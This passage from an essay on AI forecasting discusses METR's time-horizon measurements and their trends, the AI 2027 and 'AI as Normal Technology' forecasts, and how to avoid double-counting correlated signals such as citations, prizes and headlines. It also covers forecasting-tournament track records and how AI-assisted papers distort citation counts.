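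Gartner was right that many companies were disappointed, but wrong if the trough means a collapse in interest or use. Linden and Fenn's 2003 guide supports that definition of the trough, since it puts adoption at that stage at under 5% of potential users. By September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide was using an OpenAI product every week. Mora-López and colleagues suggest that generative AI may have skipped some phases of the curve because it reached individuals directly, as a free tool, whereas companies usually buy a new technology first. Employees could keep using a chatbot at home even if their company's pilot project disappointed.

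### How much one technology can prove

"Attention Is All You Need," the paper that introduced the transformer, is enough to show that a leading conference can overlook the most important paper it publishes when giving awards. Neural networks show that a technology can recover after the press has lost interest in it twice.

Artificial intelligence is one case, so it provides very little evidence about how often a signal works. Suppose one forecaster believes that early citations flag 90% of the technologies that later matter and another believes they flag 30%. The fact that citations flagged the transformer favors the first forecaster by only three to one. The case provides no evidence about how often signals raise false alarms, because AI succeeded.

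The trough prediction is just as hard to score. A forecaster who trusted *The Economist*'s 2024 estimate would have given generative AI a 40% chance of recovering from a trough, so a recovery would be only weak evidence against that estimate.

Splitting AI into parts such as expert systems, adversarial networks and AlphaGo adds cases, but they aren't independent, because the same journalists, funders and researchers moved from one to the next. Anyone who lists the cases today also knows how each one turned out. A better test would start with all 679 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2017. Researchers could record which papers won awards, which the press mentioned, and how many citations each had after one, two and three years, then ask engineers which of the papers' methods are in products today. One year has so few important papers that they would need to cover perhaps ten years of the conference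 before the likelihood ratios meant much.

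## How much weight to give the signals in forecasts of AI

A forecaster may want to know what AI systems will be able to do by a certain date, or how much they will change the economy and society (their transformativeness). Researchers now measure ability directly, so citations, prizes and headlines add little to forecasts of it. Nobody has a comparable measure of transformativeness, which leaves much more room for disagreement.

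### Measuring what AI can do

The best-known measure of ability is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. An AI model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

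chance of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's time horizon, and β measures how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. If h is four hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance of completing a one-hour task, 50% for a four-hour task and 33% for an eight-hour task.

A model with a four-hour horizon typically works for less than four hours, because AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. It also can't necessarily do half a day of an employee's job. METR's tasks come with full instructions and a result that a computer can check, and METR compares its professionals to new hires who don't yet know the project. Success also varies between tasks of similar length. When GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks lasting between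 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

Kwa and colleagues estimated the best model's time horizon at about 50 minutes in early 2025, and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated a doubling every 131 days since 2023. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported a doubling about every 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models. Extending the original trend from 50 minutes would have predicted only about six hours by then. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows a little more than threefold a year, compared with tenfold for one that doubles every 3.6 months.

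Kinniment and colleagues also found that abilities are getting harder to measure, partly because METR has few tasks that the best models fail. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Adding longer tasks helps, but timing two professionals on each of 50 tasks that last 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of work. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times in the new set of tasks are estimates.

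Errors in the human times affect the trend much less than they affect the horizons themselves. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data in several ways, and the doubling time never moved by as much as 10%. But taking account of people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A forecaster should therefore trust the doubling time more than the figure of 27 hours. (The reanalysis couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which could change the doubling time too.)

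The same proportional increase in the horizon is also harder at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, so going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the early growth in horizons may have come from this easier range, which the best models had passed by 2025.

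Judgment is the hardest ability to measure. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff scored the designs much as a prize jury would. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the staff found none of the designs useful, although the newest models came much closer than those of a year earlier. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Epoch AI, a research institute, found that AI progress has recently sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, and warns that progress in other work may not have sped up as much. For work that computers can't check, forecasters still depend on expert opinion.

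### What a headline adds to the trend

Whether any public model will have a 200-hour horizon by the end of 2027 depends on how fast the horizon doubles. Starting from 27 hours in November 2026, it has to double 2.9 times. That would take until about October 2027 at 3.6 months per doubling, and until July 2028 at seven months. A front-page story about a new model or a Nobel Prize for work from the 1980s is little help in predicting which rate will hold.

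Media coverage adds little to a forecast when the forecaster already knows most of what the journalist knew. In an invented example, 45% of the AI models that later prove important get a front-page story, compared with 15% of the others, so the likelihood ratio is 3. But newspapers often write about a model because it did well on tests. Among models with the same test results, the shares might be 63% and 60%. That ratio of 1.05 would raise a 50% forecast only to 51%.

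A signal adds more to a forecast when it covers something the tests don't measure. METR's tasks don't involve robots or laboratory experiments, so a prize from engineers who have watched a robot work could be informative. An award for a new training method might also help before anyone has used the method in a large model. Once someone has, its effect should show up in the test results.

Extending a trend worked well in 2026. In January, Cotra's middle estimate for the longest horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 and a 20% chance of more than 40. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, Cotra wrote that the forecasts for software engineering felt "much too conservative". In November, METR reported 27 hours, which is close to the January estimate, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

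### Two forecasts of AI's impact

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in *AI 2027* that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade would exceed that of the Industrial Revolution (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). In their scenario, AI takes over AI research and so speeds up its own improvement.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought the group's forecasts forward in November. They expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this as the point when a company would rather rely on AI alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

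Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was improving its AI about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

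*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop progress from speeding up further. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders therefore have to rely on METR's judgment, as they would on a prize jury's.

In "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue instead that AI will change the economy over decades. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" doesn't mean unimportant. They expect the change to be slow because, after AI methods improve, companies still have to build useful products, and people and organizations have to change how they work. Each step takes time, especially where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine.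 They also doubt that benchmark scores show how useful a system is in real work.

This disagreement is largely about whether AI that improves itself would still have to wait for the rest of the economy, so faster progress on METR's tasks would not settle it. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept a 200-hour horizon and still expect hospitals and banks to adopt AI slowly. The AI Futures Project could agree about hospitals and banks but expect an explosive decade anyway, because AI research happens inside a few companies that can adopt their own tools immediately.

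Data from real work give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates extrapolated from METR's chart with internal data that OpenAI and Google published. Faisal reports that, at an 80% success rate, the horizon on real tasks was about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The extrapolated estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

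This gap is probably too large to be a measurement error, but its exact size is uncertain. Naam estimated the METR horizons from an index that combines many benchmarks, and employees may give models some impossible tasks. The data also come from OpenAI and Google, while the AI Futures Project's forecast relies mainly on Anthropic, which has published less.

Citations, prizes and headlines hardly help to decide between the two views, because forecasters would expect plenty of them under either. The 2024 Nobel Prizes, for example, are as consistent with AI taking 40 years to change the economy as with it taking five. Adoption figures are more useful, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, or productivity in the companies that use it most. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) have begun using revenue and the speed-up that programmers get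 from AI, partly because nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace programmers. Because the technologies that Kalyani and colleagues traced through job adverts spread slowly, forecasters have good reason to start closer to Narayanan and Kapoor's view and to move away from it if adoption proves unusually fast.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Signals often arrive together. For example, researchers cite a paper heavily, a jury that knows its citation record gives it a prize, and a newspaper reports the prize. In the table, each signal has a likelihood ratio of 3 on its own, and the technology starts with a 10% chance of having a large impact (odds of 1 to 9).

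| Evidence so far | Chance if the signals are independent | Chance if they overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 10% | 10% |
| Many citations | 25% | 25% |
| Many citations and a prize | 50% | 29% |
| Many citations, a prize and a headline | 75% | 31% |

Treating the signals as independent multiplies the odds by 3 for each signal, giving 27 to 9. In the last column, the prize adds much less evidence once the citations are known. Among heavily cited technologies, 36% of those that come to matter win the prize, compared with 30% of the rest, a ratio of 1.2. Among those that also win the prize, all of those that come to matter get the headline, compared with 90% of the rest, a ratio of 1.11. Together the three signals multiply the odds by 3 × 1.2 × 1.11, or about 4, giving 4 to 9.

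The mistake more than doubles the forecast, and it is easy to make because the ratio of 3 is correct for each signal separately. To avoid it, forecasters need to know how often a signal appears among technologies that have the others. Nobody seems to have measured this, so the ratios for AI have to be guesses.

The same problem affects whole forecasts. Lifland and colleagues estimated in several ways when a superhuman AI researcher will arrive. Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gave February 2027. Extending the recent pace of progress gave July or September 2027, extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated gave late 2027, and extending workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028.

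The agreement between Lifland and colleagues' four methods is closer to one piece of evidence than to four, because most of the methods rely on METR's assessment or on what AI companies and their staff report about themselves. Lifland and colleagues say the METR report influenced them more than anything else. If METR's estimate of a doubled pace is too high, several of the dates are too early.

### How forecasts of AI have done

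Heavily discounting excitement about AI would have been a mistake in recent years, though a forecaster who had read about flying trains and social TV might have done so. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which specialists and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) made forecasts about AI and other subjects, and in 2025 it scored the early results.

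AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the specialists 8.6%. Both groups also underestimated AI's scores on standard tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. Depending on the test, the superforecasters had given the results AI achieved by mid-2025 a 7% to 20% chance, and the specialists 21% to 44%.

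The specialists did better, but the evidence for their outlook is weaker than it looks. The Olympiad result favors their outlook by a likelihood ratio of 3.7 (8.6 divided by 2.3). Multiplying in the three tests would make the ratio much larger, but it would again count the same evidence more than once, because the same general improvement in AI models produced all four results.

Enthusiasts have also been wrong. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, and raised this to about 75% after more data came in. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) has since moved Kokotajlo's middle estimate of when an AI will be able to replace programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, a shift that took about three months. In August, the group's model badly underestimated the speed-up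 that METR reported in November.

The same people were therefore too optimistic in 2025 and too cautious in the summer of 2026. No fixed correction for hype would have removed both errors. Wider ranges and frequent checks against measured results would have helped more. Even the scenario's 65% was a very fast pace, and someone who dismissed it as hype would probably have been further from the truth.

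### Why citation counts need a new baseline

The citation studies in earlier sections used papers that people wrote without much help from AI, but the way papers are written has changed quickly. In October 2026, arXiv, the server where many physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers, limited each person to two submissions a month (*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). Submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to about 40,000 a month, and they still rose in October. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed contributions from AI, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

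A surge in papers inflates citation counts even if no paper has become more important. If a field publishes 10,000 papers a year and each cites ten papers from the latest three years, 30,000 recent papers share 100,000 citations a year, an average of 3.3 each. If output doubles, there are 200,000 citations that year but only 40,000 recent papers to receive them, so the average rises to 5. It falls back to 3.3 two years later if output stays at the new level. A threshold of five citations would pick out papers well above average before the surge, but ordinary ones in the year it happens.

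Comparing each paper with others from the same field and month corrects for most of this, but not for changes in who chooses the references. If an AI model suggests them, it may favor papers that were already famous when it was trained, which would strengthen the rich-get-richer effect and hide good new work. A few people could also easily raise a paper's citation count by producing many papers that cite it. These effects are possible, but nobody has yet measured how they change the link between early citations and later impact.

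Even moderate noise would weaken the signal considerably. In the study by Poege and colleagues, a place in the top 1% by early citations had a likelihood ratio of about 12. If half of those places went to papers chosen at random, the ratio would fall to about 5.5. Early citations would still be useful, but a forecaster who kept using 12 would be much too confident.

AI involvement isn't a reason to dismiss a paper, since AI now produces important new proofs. AI companies keep many of their methods secret. Anthropic, for example, told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that could speed up its competitors. Citation counts miss unpublished methods, so a lack of citations is weak evidence that a company has nothing new.

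### Updating on a new signal

When a prize, a surge in citations or a wave of headlines appears, a forecaster can handle it in six steps.

1. Write down exactly what the forecast is about, including the date and whether it concerns AI's abilities or its effect on the economy.
2. Start from a measured trend if there is one, such as the time horizon. Otherwise, start from how often similar technologies have had an impact that large in the same period.
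3. Ask how often the signal would appear for a technology that goes on to disappoint, given everything already in the forecast. If a story only repeats a test result that the forecast includes, ignore it.
4. Multiply the odds by the full likelihood ratio for the strongest signal, and by much smaller ratios for signals that depend on it.
5. For citations, compare the paper only with others from the same field and month, and reduce any ratio that comes from older studies.
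6. Record the new forecast and score it when the date arrives.

For example, a new training method might start with a 10% chance that leading AI companies will use it within three years. With the overlapping ratios from the table, early citations raise this to 25%, and a best-paper award then raises it to 29%. A newspaper story about the award should not change the estimate. If an independent laboratory then finds that the method halves training costs, the chance rises to 76%, assuming such a result is eight times as common among methods that companies adopt as among those they don't.
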